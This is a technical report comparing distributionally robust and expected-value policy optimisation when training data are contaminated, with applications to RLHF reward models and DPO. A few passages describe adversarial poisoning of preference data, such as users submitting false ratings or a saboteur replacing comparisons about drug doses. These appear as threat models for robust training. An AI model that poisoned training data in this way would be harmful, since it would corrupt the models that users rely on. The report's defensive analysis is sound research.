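# Distributionally Robust and Expected-Value Policy Optimisation under Contaminated Training Data

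## Average performance, worst-case performance and corrupted data

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a system can take in a given situation. Expected-value optimisation means choosing the policy with the best average result under the distribution that produced the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing the policy whose average result is best under the worst distribution in a chosen set, usually of distributions close to the training data. This worst-case reasoning goes back to the decision theory of the 1950s and to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which ranks each decision by its worst possible outcome.

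Both methods start from training data, which are often partly wrong. Data are contaminated when a fraction ε of them comes from a source other than the one the learner wants to learn from, such as a bored annotator, a broken sensor or a saboteur. Whether a method called "robust" protects against these errors depends on where they enter and on what the method treats as uncertain. This matters for language models because developers train them partly on human judgements about which of two responses is better, and those judgements contain many mistakes.

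### The two objectives

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, introduces policies with the example of a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the possible actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward, a number that scores each step, is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The expected return of a policy π is

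$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The average is over the sequences τ of states and actions that the policy produces, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. For language models, the prompt x is usually the state, the whole response y is the action, and the episode ends after that one action, so the sum reduces to a single reward r(x, y).

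Statisticians usually work with a loss, a cost to make small, and a reward with its sign reversed will serve as one. Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy, ξ for one record of data and ℓ(θ, ξ) for the loss on that record. If P is the distribution that produces the records, the expected-value objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta,\xi)].$$

The learner does not know P, so it minimises the average loss over n records, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,\xi_i)$. If the records are independent draws from P, this average approaches the true expectation by the law of large numbers, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, 10,000 records give an average with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. This guarantee applies only to parameters fixed before seeing the data. A learner who compares thousands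 of settings on the same sample will tend to overfit by picking one whose average is low partly by luck. A richer class of policies therefore needs more data.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, place the worst-case objective beside this one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,\xi)],\qquad \mathcal{B}_\rho=\{Q: D(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho\}.$$

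Here $\hat P_n$ is the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each record, and D is a measure of distance between distributions. The choice of D determines which distributions fall inside the ambiguity set $\mathcal{B}_\rho$, and the radius ρ sets how far from the data the worst case may lie. At ρ = 0 the set contains only $\hat P_n$, and DRO becomes ordinary averaging.

Expected-value optimisation and DRO can select different policies from the same data. Suppose 90% of the prompts in a dataset are routine and 10% are medical. Policy A has an average loss of 0.1 on routine prompts and 0.8 on medical ones, while policy B has an average loss of 0.2 on both. The expected loss is 0.17 for A and 0.20 for B, so expected-value optimisation selects A. If the ambiguity set contains every mix with up to 30% medical prompts, the worst mix raises A's loss to 0.31 and leaves B's at 0.20, so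 DRO selects B. If the mix then stays at 10% medical, B's average loss is 0.03 higher than A's.

### From the clean source to actual use

The letter P hides several different distributions. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, arrange them in a chain, which in slightly adapted notation reads

$$P_{\text{clean}}\xrightarrow{\ \text{contamination}\ }P_{\text{train}}\xrightarrow{\ \text{sampling}\ }\hat P_n\xrightarrow{\ \text{distribution shift}\ }P_{\text{use}}.$$

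| Distribution | Meaning | Example in preference data |
|---|---|---|
| $P_{\text{clean}}$ | The source the learner wants to learn from | Comparisons by careful annotators who follow the instructions |
| $P_{\text{train}}$ | The source that actually produces the records | The same comparisons mixed with careless or false ones |
| $\hat P_n$ | The finite sample | The dataset on the developer's disk |
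| $P_{\text{use}}$ | The conditions in which the policy works | The prompts and wishes of users after release |

Each arrow introduces a different error. Contamination is the gap between $P_{\text{clean}}$ and $P_{\text{train}}$. Sampling error is the gap between $P_{\text{train}}$ and the n records drawn from it. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those in which people use the policy. Its arrow starts at the sample because the sample is all the learner has when choosing a policy, but Li and colleagues measure the shift from $P_{\text{clean}}$. Contamination happens before the learner chooses a policy and shift happens afterward, and Blanchet and colleagues argue that this order calls for opposite corrections.

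More data cures sampling error only. As n grows, the average loss settles on the expectation under $P_{\text{train}}$, whatever $P_{\text{clean}}$ may be. If a fraction ε of the records comes from a bad source Q, some algebra gives the size of the remaining error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{clean}}}[\ell]=\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{clean}}}[\ell]\big).$$

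If the loss is between 0 and 1, the error is at most ε, but if the loss is unbounded, a single corrupted record can make the error arbitrarily large. For example, if 99 people are 170 cm tall and a clerk enters the height of one more as 17,000 cm, the average of the hundred recorded heights is about 338 cm.

### Models of contamination

The oldest formal model comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964:

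$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,Q.$$

Each record comes from the clean source with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε. An adversary may choose Q but cannot see the clean records first (*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, 2019). The number of bad records among n records is random, with a fixed mean of εn (*Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints*, 2023). With 1,000 records and ε = 5%, the expected number is 50, with a standard deviation of about seven.

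The strong contamination model gives the adversary more power. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm, inspects n clean records and replaces a fraction ε of them with anything it likes. Li and colleagues require ε to be below one half, since beyond that point the false records could outnumber the true ones. A Huber adversary can only add points, whereas this one can also remove them. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) treats this as one of two differences that make the strong model harder. Removal matters most for rare cases. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons concern drug doses, an adversary who can replace 1% of the data can replace all 100 with innocent-looking comparisons.

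Contamination in total variation lies between these two models. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to the same event. The adversary may pick any $P_{\text{train}}$ within distance ε of $P_{\text{clean}}$, so it can shift probability away from some records as well as towards others, but it still acts before the sample is drawn.

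Each record in preference data holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Some kinds of error in this data fit these models better than others. Careless labelling fits Huber's model closely. If an annotator picks at random in 10% of comparisons, about half of those picks will be right by luck, so roughly 5% of the annotator's records will be label flips, in which the worse response is labelled "preferred". Even careful annotators can produce labels that carry little information. Lambert reproduces a pair of ChatGPT responses so close in content that a choice between them says little about which is better.

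Systematic error is harder to fit into the contamination model. Lambert lists several annotator habits that developers may not think to mention in their instructions: favouring longer answers or certain formatting, favouring flattery or agreement, and judging a response by its opening words. These errors point the same way, so more labels from the same people only measure the bias more precisely. They also strain the assumption that 1 − ε of the data is clean, because if nearly every annotator prefers length for its own sake, a statistical method has no clean majority to recover.

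The strong model is designed for deliberate poisoning. Companies collect some of their preference data from users inside their products, and a group of users could submit false ratings on prompts it chooses. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) distinguishes earlier work on preference learning in which each label flips with a fixed probability from work in which an adversary corrupts a fixed fraction of the dataset.

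### From comparisons to a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons to train a policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its three-step recipe became standard. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. In the first step, people wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second step, annotators ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement. In the third step, the language model generated responses to 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards responses that the reward model scored highly.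 Developers now run many more rounds and combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

A reward model needs some assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

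Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. An honest annotator will therefore choose the lower-scoring response 27% of the time when the gap is 1, which means that a surprising label is weak evidence of corruption. Writing $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost, developers fit the reward model by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

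This is the expected-value objective again, with one comparison as the record ξ.

In the third step the policy maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the log ratio of their probability under that policy to their probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that a penalty on this divergence is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses whose scores are unreliable. This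 leads to over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The exact solution to the KL-penalised problem is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by 2.7 when β = 1 and by 7.4 when β = 0.5. Errors in the reward model therefore move the policy further when β is small.

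Rafailov and colleagues turned this solution around. They solved it for the reward, which becomes β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, that term cancels, and the policy can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). With $h_\theta$ standing for the log-ratio, its loss is

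$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

All three formulas average over a dataset, and each has a worst-case counterpart. For both the reward model and DPO, Mandal and colleagues replace the average loss with its maximum over nearby distributions of comparisons. In the policy step, they take the minimum of the penalised reward over nearby distributions of prompts. They aim to keep a model reliable when users' prompts differ from the training prompts. Wrong labels are a separate problem, and the same formula can behave quite differently when the training data contains them.

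The earlier example with policies A and B shows how. Expected-value optimisation picked A, and DRO picked B because A did badly on a tenth of the records. If those records are genuine medical prompts, and such prompts become more common after release, B is the better policy. If the records are instead corrupted, their losses carry no information about the task. On the clean data A has a loss of 0.1 and B has a loss of 0.2, so DRO has chosen the worse policy by giving extra weight to the corruption. A learner who sees only the high losses often cannot tell the two cases apart. Which objective gives the better policy on clean data or in actual use, and under what conditions?

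## What counts as a worst case

What counts as a worst case depends first on which distributions the ambiguity set contains. The maximum in DRO is like an adversary picking a distribution from the set after seeing the policy. With some sets, the adversary can only reweight existing records. With others, it can add records that nobody has collected or alter a record's content, for example by rewording a prompt.

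### Reweighting the records

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, group several common distances into one family, the φ-divergences. Suppose a distribution Q gives record i the weight $q_i$, where the data give it 1/n. If Q stays on the observed records, the divergence is

$$D_\phi(Q,\hat P_n)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(n q_i),$$

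where φ is a convex function that equals zero at 1, so leaving every weight alone costs nothing. Choosing φ(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and φ(s) = ½|s − 1| gives total variation. RLHF uses the KL divergence to compare two policies, whereas here it compares two distributions of data. For KL and chi-squared, φ grows faster than s itself, and any weight on a record outside the data makes the divergence infinite. The adversary can then only reweight what the developer has collected.

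Finding n worst-case weights looks expensive, but duality replaces them with two unknowns. For any radius ρ > 0, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case average loss over a KL or chi-squared set equals

$$\inf_{\eta,\ \lambda>0}\ \eta+\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda\,\phi^*\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad \phi^*(t)=\sup_{s\ge 0}\,\{ts-\phi(s)\}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on record i, λ acts as a price per unit of divergence, and η makes the weights sum to one. For KL, solving for η leaves a single unknown:

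$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\ \lambda\rho+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big),\qquad q_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\lambda}.$$

If the best λ is 1, a record whose loss is 2 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. A larger radius ρ lowers λ, which makes the weights rise faster with loss. At ρ = log n, or about 9.2 for 10,000 records, the adversary can put all the weight on the single worst record.

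The chi-squared set has an even simpler solution. With $\bar\ell$ for the average loss and s for its standard deviation across the records,

$$q_i=\frac1n\Big(1+\sqrt{\rho}\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\Big),\qquad \text{worst-case loss}=\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho}\,s.$$

The radius limits the average squared change in relative weight to ρ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the most damaging change is proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$. At ρ = 0.01, a record one standard deviation above the average gains 10% in weight, and a record three standard deviations above it gains 30%. Once this formula would make some weight negative, the adversary instead drops the records with the lowest losses, and the weights become $\frac1n\max\{0,\,1+(\ell_i-\eta)/2\lambda\}$. Under KL, weights rise exponentially with the loss rather than linearly, so a few extreme records can dominate.

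### Moving the records

A Wasserstein set limits how far the adversary moves the records. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which probability must travel to turn one into the other. Kuhn and colleagues give the dual for a set of radius ρ:

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-\xi_i\|\big\}.$$

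For each record $\xi_i$, the adversary searches for a new position z where the loss is high enough to outweigh a penalty on the distance moved. Suppose that records can lie anywhere in a space of real vectors, and that the loss is convex in the record and its steepest slope, the Lipschitz constant, is finite. The worst-case loss is then the average loss plus the radius ρ times that slope. Usually no single distribution attains this value, but the adversary can get ever closer to it by moving a shrinking share q of the probability over a growing distance ρ/q. A radius of 0.01 therefore allows the adversary to move every record by 0.01, or one record in 10,000 by 100.

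The ∞-Wasserstein set allows no record to move farther than ρ. On a closed and bounded data space, the worst-case loss is found by taking the highest loss within distance ρ of each record and averaging these values over the records. Adversarial training, which trains a neural network on inputs slightly altered to mislead it, uses this objective.

The definition of distance also determines which parts of a record the adversary can change. Blanchet and colleagues describe a distance that is infinite between records with different labels. Applied to preference data, it would stop the adversary from relabelling a comparison, but the adversary could still edit the two responses until the recorded label no longer fitted them. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists a robust form of DPO with either a Wasserstein or a KL set around the preference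 data. The Wasserstein version covers altered comparisons, while the KL version covers only changes in how often the existing ones appear.

### Adding and removing records

Total variation is a φ-divergence, and it is also the transport cost when every move costs 1, whatever the distance. An adversary with radius ρ can therefore take a share ρ of the probability and put it anywhere. It removes the records with the lowest losses and creates new ones with the highest loss possible. Write $T_a$ for the average loss over the worst share a of the data, which people in finance call conditional value-at-risk. If the data space is closed and bounded and the loss has no upward gaps in its limits (upper semicontinuity), Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is

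$$\rho\,\sup_z \ell(z)+(1-\rho)\,T_{1-\rho}.$$

If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss is infinite at every positive radius. The logistic loss used for reward models and DPO has no upper limit unless the developer bounds the scores. Much of the literature avoids this problem by restricting the adversary to the observed records, which replaces the supremum with the highest observed loss. If the highest observed loss is 3 and the highest possible loss is 50, the first term at ρ = 0.1 is 0.3 with this restriction and 5 without it.

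Huber's contamination model leads to two narrower sets, one for additions and one for removals. The forward set contains every distribution of the form

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{train}}+\varepsilon\,Q,\qquad Q\ \text{arbitrary}.$$

The ε-contamination model describes future conditions in which a share ε of cases comes from an arbitrary new distribution and the rest follow the training distribution. The worst-case expected loss is therefore $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}[\ell]+\varepsilon\sup\ell$. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) shows that if the new cases can only repeat observed records, the worst case puts the whole share ε on the record with the highest loss.

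The inverse set concerns the past. It contains the clean distributions that could have produced the data the learner sees. In Huber's model $P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon Q$, and since $\varepsilon Q$ cannot be negative, every event E satisfies

$$P_{\text{train}}(E)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{clean}}(E)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dP_{\text{clean}}}{dP_{\text{train}}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

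Conversely, if a distribution P obeys this bound, then $P_{\text{train}}$ is a mixture of P and $Q=(P_{\text{train}}-(1-\varepsilon)P)/\varepsilon$, with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Q is a valid distribution because the bound makes it non-negative and its total probability is one. The data alone therefore cannot exclude any member of the set.

In a sample, the bound caps each weight at $1/((1-\varepsilon)n)$. The adversary gives the highest-loss records this maximum until the weight runs out and gives the rest nothing. With 1,000 records and ε = 5%, the 950 records with the highest losses each get a weight of 1/950, and the other 50 get zero. The worst-case loss is $T_{1-\varepsilon}$, which also has a one-variable dual:

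$$T_{1-\varepsilon}=\min_\gamma\ \gamma+\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}\big[\max\{\ell-\gamma,0\}\big].$$

DRO over the inverse set thus treats the best-fitting records as the corrupted ones. The set also contains many other possible accounts of the data, including some in which the worst-fitting records are corrupted. Extra knowledge about the clean source can rule out some of these accounts. For example, Blanchet and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimates an average from corrupted data. It uses the same cap on the weights but also requires the reweighted records to have a plausible spread in every direction.

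In a finite sample, the inverse set's guarantee can fail in two ways. First, the number of bad records varies by chance. If the true rate is 5%, more than 5% of a sample of 1,000 will be bad nearly half the time, and a cap based on ε = 5% then excludes the distribution that weights the clean records equally. Setting ε at 6.5% leaves a margin of about two standard deviations. Second, under strong contamination, a saboteur may replace all the comparisons about drug doses, and reweighting the remaining records cannot restore them. A total variation set of radius ε still contains the original sample if it allows records that are missing from the contaminated one.

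### Two policies, several adversaries

The worst case depends heavily on what the adversary can do, as two new example policies show. Policy A earns a reward of 10 on 90% of prompts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 9. Policy B earns 8 on every prompt, so expected-value optimisation selects A. Because these are rewards, the adversary now looks for the lowest average.

In this case the adversary can add a share ε of new prompts, as in the forward set, but cannot change the policies' true rewards on any prompt. It adds prompts on which A fails, so A's worst-case value is 9(1 − ε), while B's stays at 8. The two are equal at ε = 1/9, or about 11%, and DRO selects B when ε is larger.

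If the adversary can also set the rewards on its share of cases anywhere between 0 and 10, it gives each policy 0 there, and the values become 9(1 − ε) for A and 8(1 − ε) for B. A has the higher value for every ε below 1. With any number of policies, if the worst outcome on the adversary's share is equally bad for all of them, the worst-case value is (1 − ε) times the expected reward plus a constant. DRO then selects the same policy as expected-value optimisation, and the only difference is a lower reported value. Doubt about rewards therefore needs a more careful model, such as a set of plausible reward functions, than an adversary that can make every outcome bad.

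For the inverse set, suppose contamination may have distorted the mix of prompts in the data but left the rewards correct. Failures make up 10% of the observed prompts, so they make up at most 0.1/(1 − ε) of the clean source, and A's worst-case value is 10 − 1/(1 − ε). At ε = 20% this is 8.75, and DRO keeps A. The forward set at the same ε gives A only 7.2, and DRO switches to B. A developer who suspects that a fifth of past prompts were bogus should therefore deploy A, while one who fears that a fifth of future prompts will be unfamiliar should deploy B.

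| Ambiguity set | Worst-case value of A | Worst-case value of B | Radius at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, rewards fixed | 9(1 − ε) | 8 | 0.111 |
| Forward, rewards open | 9(1 − ε) | 8(1 − ε) | Never |
| Inverse, rewards fixed | 10 − 1/(1 − ε) | 8 | 0.5 |
| Total variation, rewards fixed | 9 − 10ρ | 8 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared, rewards fixed | 9 − 3√ρ | 8 | 0.111 |
| KL, rewards fixed | No simple formula | 8 | 0.044 |

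The formulas hold up to the radius at which A's value reaches zero. In every set that keeps the rewards fixed, B overtakes A when failures rise from 10% to 20% of prompts. The radius at which this happens differs between sets because each measure gives the same change a different size. A radius of 0.1 is large enough to switch policies under KL and total variation, but not under the other sets in the table. The kind of change the adversary may make matters as much as its size, and any rule for choosing the radius must first specify the set.

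### Small sets as regularisers

When the radius is small, DRO behaves like ordinary averaging with a regulariser, a penalty that discourages fragile solutions. Gotoh and colleagues show that this penalty measures how fast the expected loss rises as the adversary starts to move away from the data. They call this rate the worst-case sensitivity and derive it for each set. In this report's notation, the penalties are as follows.

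| Ambiguity set | Penalty added to the average loss | When the formula holds |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | √ρ × standard deviation of the loss | Exactly, until a weight would turn negative |
| KL | √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the loss | Approximately, at small ρ |
| Total variation, observed records only | ρ × (highest − lowest loss) | Exactly, while ρ is no larger than the weight on the lowest loss |
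| Forward, observed records only | ε × (highest − average loss) | Exactly, at every ε |
| Inverse | ε × (average − lowest loss) | Approximately, at small ε within the same limit as total variation |
| 1-Wasserstein | ρ × steepest slope of the loss | Exactly, for a convex loss with a finite steepest slope on all real vectors |

The limits in the last column can be small. If all 10,000 losses in a dataset differ, the lowest has a weight of 0.0001, and the total variation penalty in the table is exact only up to a radius of 0.0001. Beyond that, the adversary has to remove records with higher losses, so the worst case grows more slowly.

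Variance penalties come from φ-divergences that are smooth near 1. Blanchet and colleagues require φ to be twice differentiable there with φ″(1) > 0, and the loss to be bounded. The worst-case loss is then the average loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/\phi''(1)}$, with an error of order ρ. The derivation repeats the chi-squared argument, because any such φ is approximately a parabola close to 1. For example, policy A's reward has a standard deviation of 3, so the approximation for KL predicts a switch to policy B at ρ = 1/18, or 0.056, whereas the switch actually occurs at 0.044.

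One reason to use an adversary rather than add the variance penalty directly is that the average loss plus a variance penalty may not be convex even when the loss is, and an optimiser can then get stuck at a poor solution. DRO avoids this because its objective is a maximum over weighted averages with non-negative weights, which is convex whenever the loss on each record is convex in the policy's parameters. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so this advantage mostly disappears for language models.

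Wasserstein sets penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to the record, which measures how much the loss changes when the data change slightly. (Training follows a different gradient, the one with respect to the policy's parameters.) The clearest case measures transport cost by squared distance. If the adversary shifts record $\xi_i$ by a small vector $\Delta_i$, the loss rises by about $\nabla_\xi\ell(\theta,\xi_i)\cdot\Delta_i$. The radius limits the average of $\|\Delta_i\|^2$ to ρ, so the adversary does best by shifting each record along its own gradient, and further where the gradient is larger. For a smooth loss and a small radius, this gives

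$$\text{worst-case loss}\ \approx\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,\xi_i)+\sqrt{\rho}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_\xi\ell(\theta,\xi_i)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

That formula uses ordinary Euclidean distance. With another norm for the distance, the gradient takes the matching dual norm.

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to the data is proportional to the parameters θ, so the penalty depends on the size of θ. Blanchet and colleagues report exact versions of this result. For logistic regression with labels the adversary cannot change and a transport cost equal to distance, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus ρ‖θ‖. For linear regression with squared error and a squared-distance transport cost, DRO reproduces the square-root LASSO, an established method that penalises large coefficients. In these models, statisticians who shrink coefficients to avoid overfitting are therefore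 solving a DRO problem in which the strength of the penalty is the radius.

A penalty changes the choice of policy only if it differs between policies. Gotoh and colleagues give an example from inventory control, in which a shop orders stock before it knows demand and loses money on both unsold goods and missed sales. Under a 1-Wasserstein set, the sensitivity is the same for every order between the lowest and highest demand in the data, so the ordinary solution remains the robust one over a wide range of radii. Even when penalties differ, the difference may be too small to change the choice. The adversary that could set the rewards on its share of cases lowered A's value by 9ε and B's by 8ε. The difference is ε, which for any ε below 1 is smaller than A's original lead of 1.

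Reducing one penalty can also increase the other. The forward penalty depends on the distance from the average to the worst outcome, and the inverse penalty on the distance from the average to the best. Suppose policy C earns 90 on a tenth of prompts and nothing on the rest, so its average is 9, the same as A's. At ε = 10%, with rewards fixed and never below zero, the forward set gives both policies a worst-case value of 8.1. The inverse set gives A about 8.9 and C zero, because all of C's successes could be corrupted records. Gotoh and colleagues warn that a DRO solution can reduce its own sensitivity measure while raising another, and so be more fragile than the ordinary solution against a different kind of error.

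## How the policy update changes

Developers usually optimise either objective by adjusting the policy's parameters θ in many small steps, each along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Switching from the average to the worst case keeps the form of this gradient but changes the weight on each record. The new weights matter most when different records would move the same parameters in different directions.

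### From the average gradient to the worst-case gradient

On a single prompt x, the policy earns $v_\theta(x)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$ on average. The rewards stay fixed as θ moves, so only the probabilities change. Since $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

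The average of this expression over prompts is the ordinary policy gradient. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ points in the direction that makes response y more likely, and the update weights each sampled response's vector by its reward. Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as an estimate of the prompt's average reward, to make the gradient estimate less noisy. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy.

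For the worst case, write $v_i(\theta)$ for the average reward on prompt i and $q_i$ for the weight that the adversary gives it:

$$V(\theta)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{B}_\rho}\sum_i q_i\,v_i(\theta),\qquad \nabla_\theta V(\theta)=\sum_i q_i^*\,\nabla_\theta v_i(\theta).$$

The worst-case weights $q^*$ also depend on θ, so the product rule seems to require an extra term, $\sum_i v_i\nabla_\theta q_i^*$. The envelope theorem shows that this term is zero. At the current θ the weights already minimise the value, and near a minimum a small shift in the weights makes no first-order difference. The chi-squared set offers a direct check. Its worst-case reward is $\bar v-\sqrt\rho\,s$, and differentiating this gives

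$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big(1-\sqrt\rho\,\frac{v_i-\bar v}{s}\Big)\nabla_\theta v_i,$$

in which the multipliers are the chi-squared weights from the previous section, with the sign changed for rewards.

The theorem requires the ambiguity set to be closed and bounded, so that a worst distribution exists, and to stay the same as θ changes. The values $v_i$ must vary smoothly with θ, and the worst distribution must be unique. If several distributions tie for worst, V has a kink, and its slope in any direction is the lowest of the slopes under the tied distributions.

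In practice, the gradient leads to the following loop:

1. Sample a batch of prompts, and several responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score the responses and average the scores for each prompt, to estimate $v_i$.
3. Compute the weights $q_i$ from these averages, using the formula for the chosen set. Prompts with low averages gain weight.
4. Take a step $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\sum_i q_i\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m (r_{ij}-b_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$, where η is the step size, m the number of responses per prompt and $b_i$ the baseline.
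5. Return to step 1, because the new policy may have a different worst case.

### An update that reverses

Policy A from the previous section earned 10 on the common 90% of prompts and 0 on the rare 10%, while policy B earned 8 everywhere. A new policy that plays A with probability p and B otherwise, whatever the prompt, earns 8 + 2p on common prompts and 8 − 8p on rare ones. Each unit increase in p therefore raises reward by 2 on common prompts and lowers it by 8 on rare ones, so the gradient depends on how the objective weights the two groups of prompts.

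| Objective | Weight on common prompts | Weight on rare prompts | Gradient in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.90 | 0.10 | +1.0 |
| Forward set, ε = 0.2, rewards fixed | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.8 |
| Inverse set, ε = 0.2, rewards fixed | 0.875 | 0.125 | +0.75 |

Expected-value training moves the policy towards A, and forward-set training moves it towards B. For a general ε, the forward gradient is 1 − 9ε, which changes sign at ε = 1/9, the radius at which B overtook A. For example, let p = σ(θ) and start at θ = 0, where p = 0.5. The gradient in θ is then a quarter of the gradient in p, so one step of size 1 raises p to 0.56 under expected-value training and lowers it to 0.45 under forward-set training.

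This example also has a kink at p = 0, where both kinds of prompt earn 8, so every distribution in the set is a worst case. The slope towards larger p is the lowest among these distributions, −0.8, so the policy stays at B.

Worst-case training can also settle on a mixture of the two policies. If B instead earns 0 on common prompts and 10 on rare ones, and the adversary can choose any mix of common and rare prompts, the combined policy earns 10p on common prompts and 10(1 − p) on rare ones. Expected-value training moves p to 1, where the policy earns nothing if only rare prompts arrive. The worst-case gradient is +10 below p = ½ and −10 above it, so training ends near ½, where the policy earns 5 under every mix of prompts. With a fixed step size, p keeps jumping back and forth across ½.

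### Protection against the policy's own bad luck

Step 2 averages the responses before the adversary applies its weights. If the adversary could weight individual responses, it would also put more weight on the policy's unlucky draws. Some developers want this, for example in trading, where a strategy with a good average may still ruin its owner. With weights on individual responses, the ambiguity set surrounds the distribution $P_\theta$ of outcomes that the policy produces, so the set changes with θ and the simple envelope argument fails.

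Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, derived the gradient for this case. It has extra terms for how the set's constraints move with the policy. For the average cost Z over the worst share α of outcomes ω, these terms vanish and the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\omega)\,(Z-z_\alpha)\ \big|\ Z>z_\alpha\big],$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the cost that the policy exceeds with probability α. Subtracting $z_\alpha$ looks like subtracting a baseline, but here it is essential, because $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$ need not average to zero within the tail.

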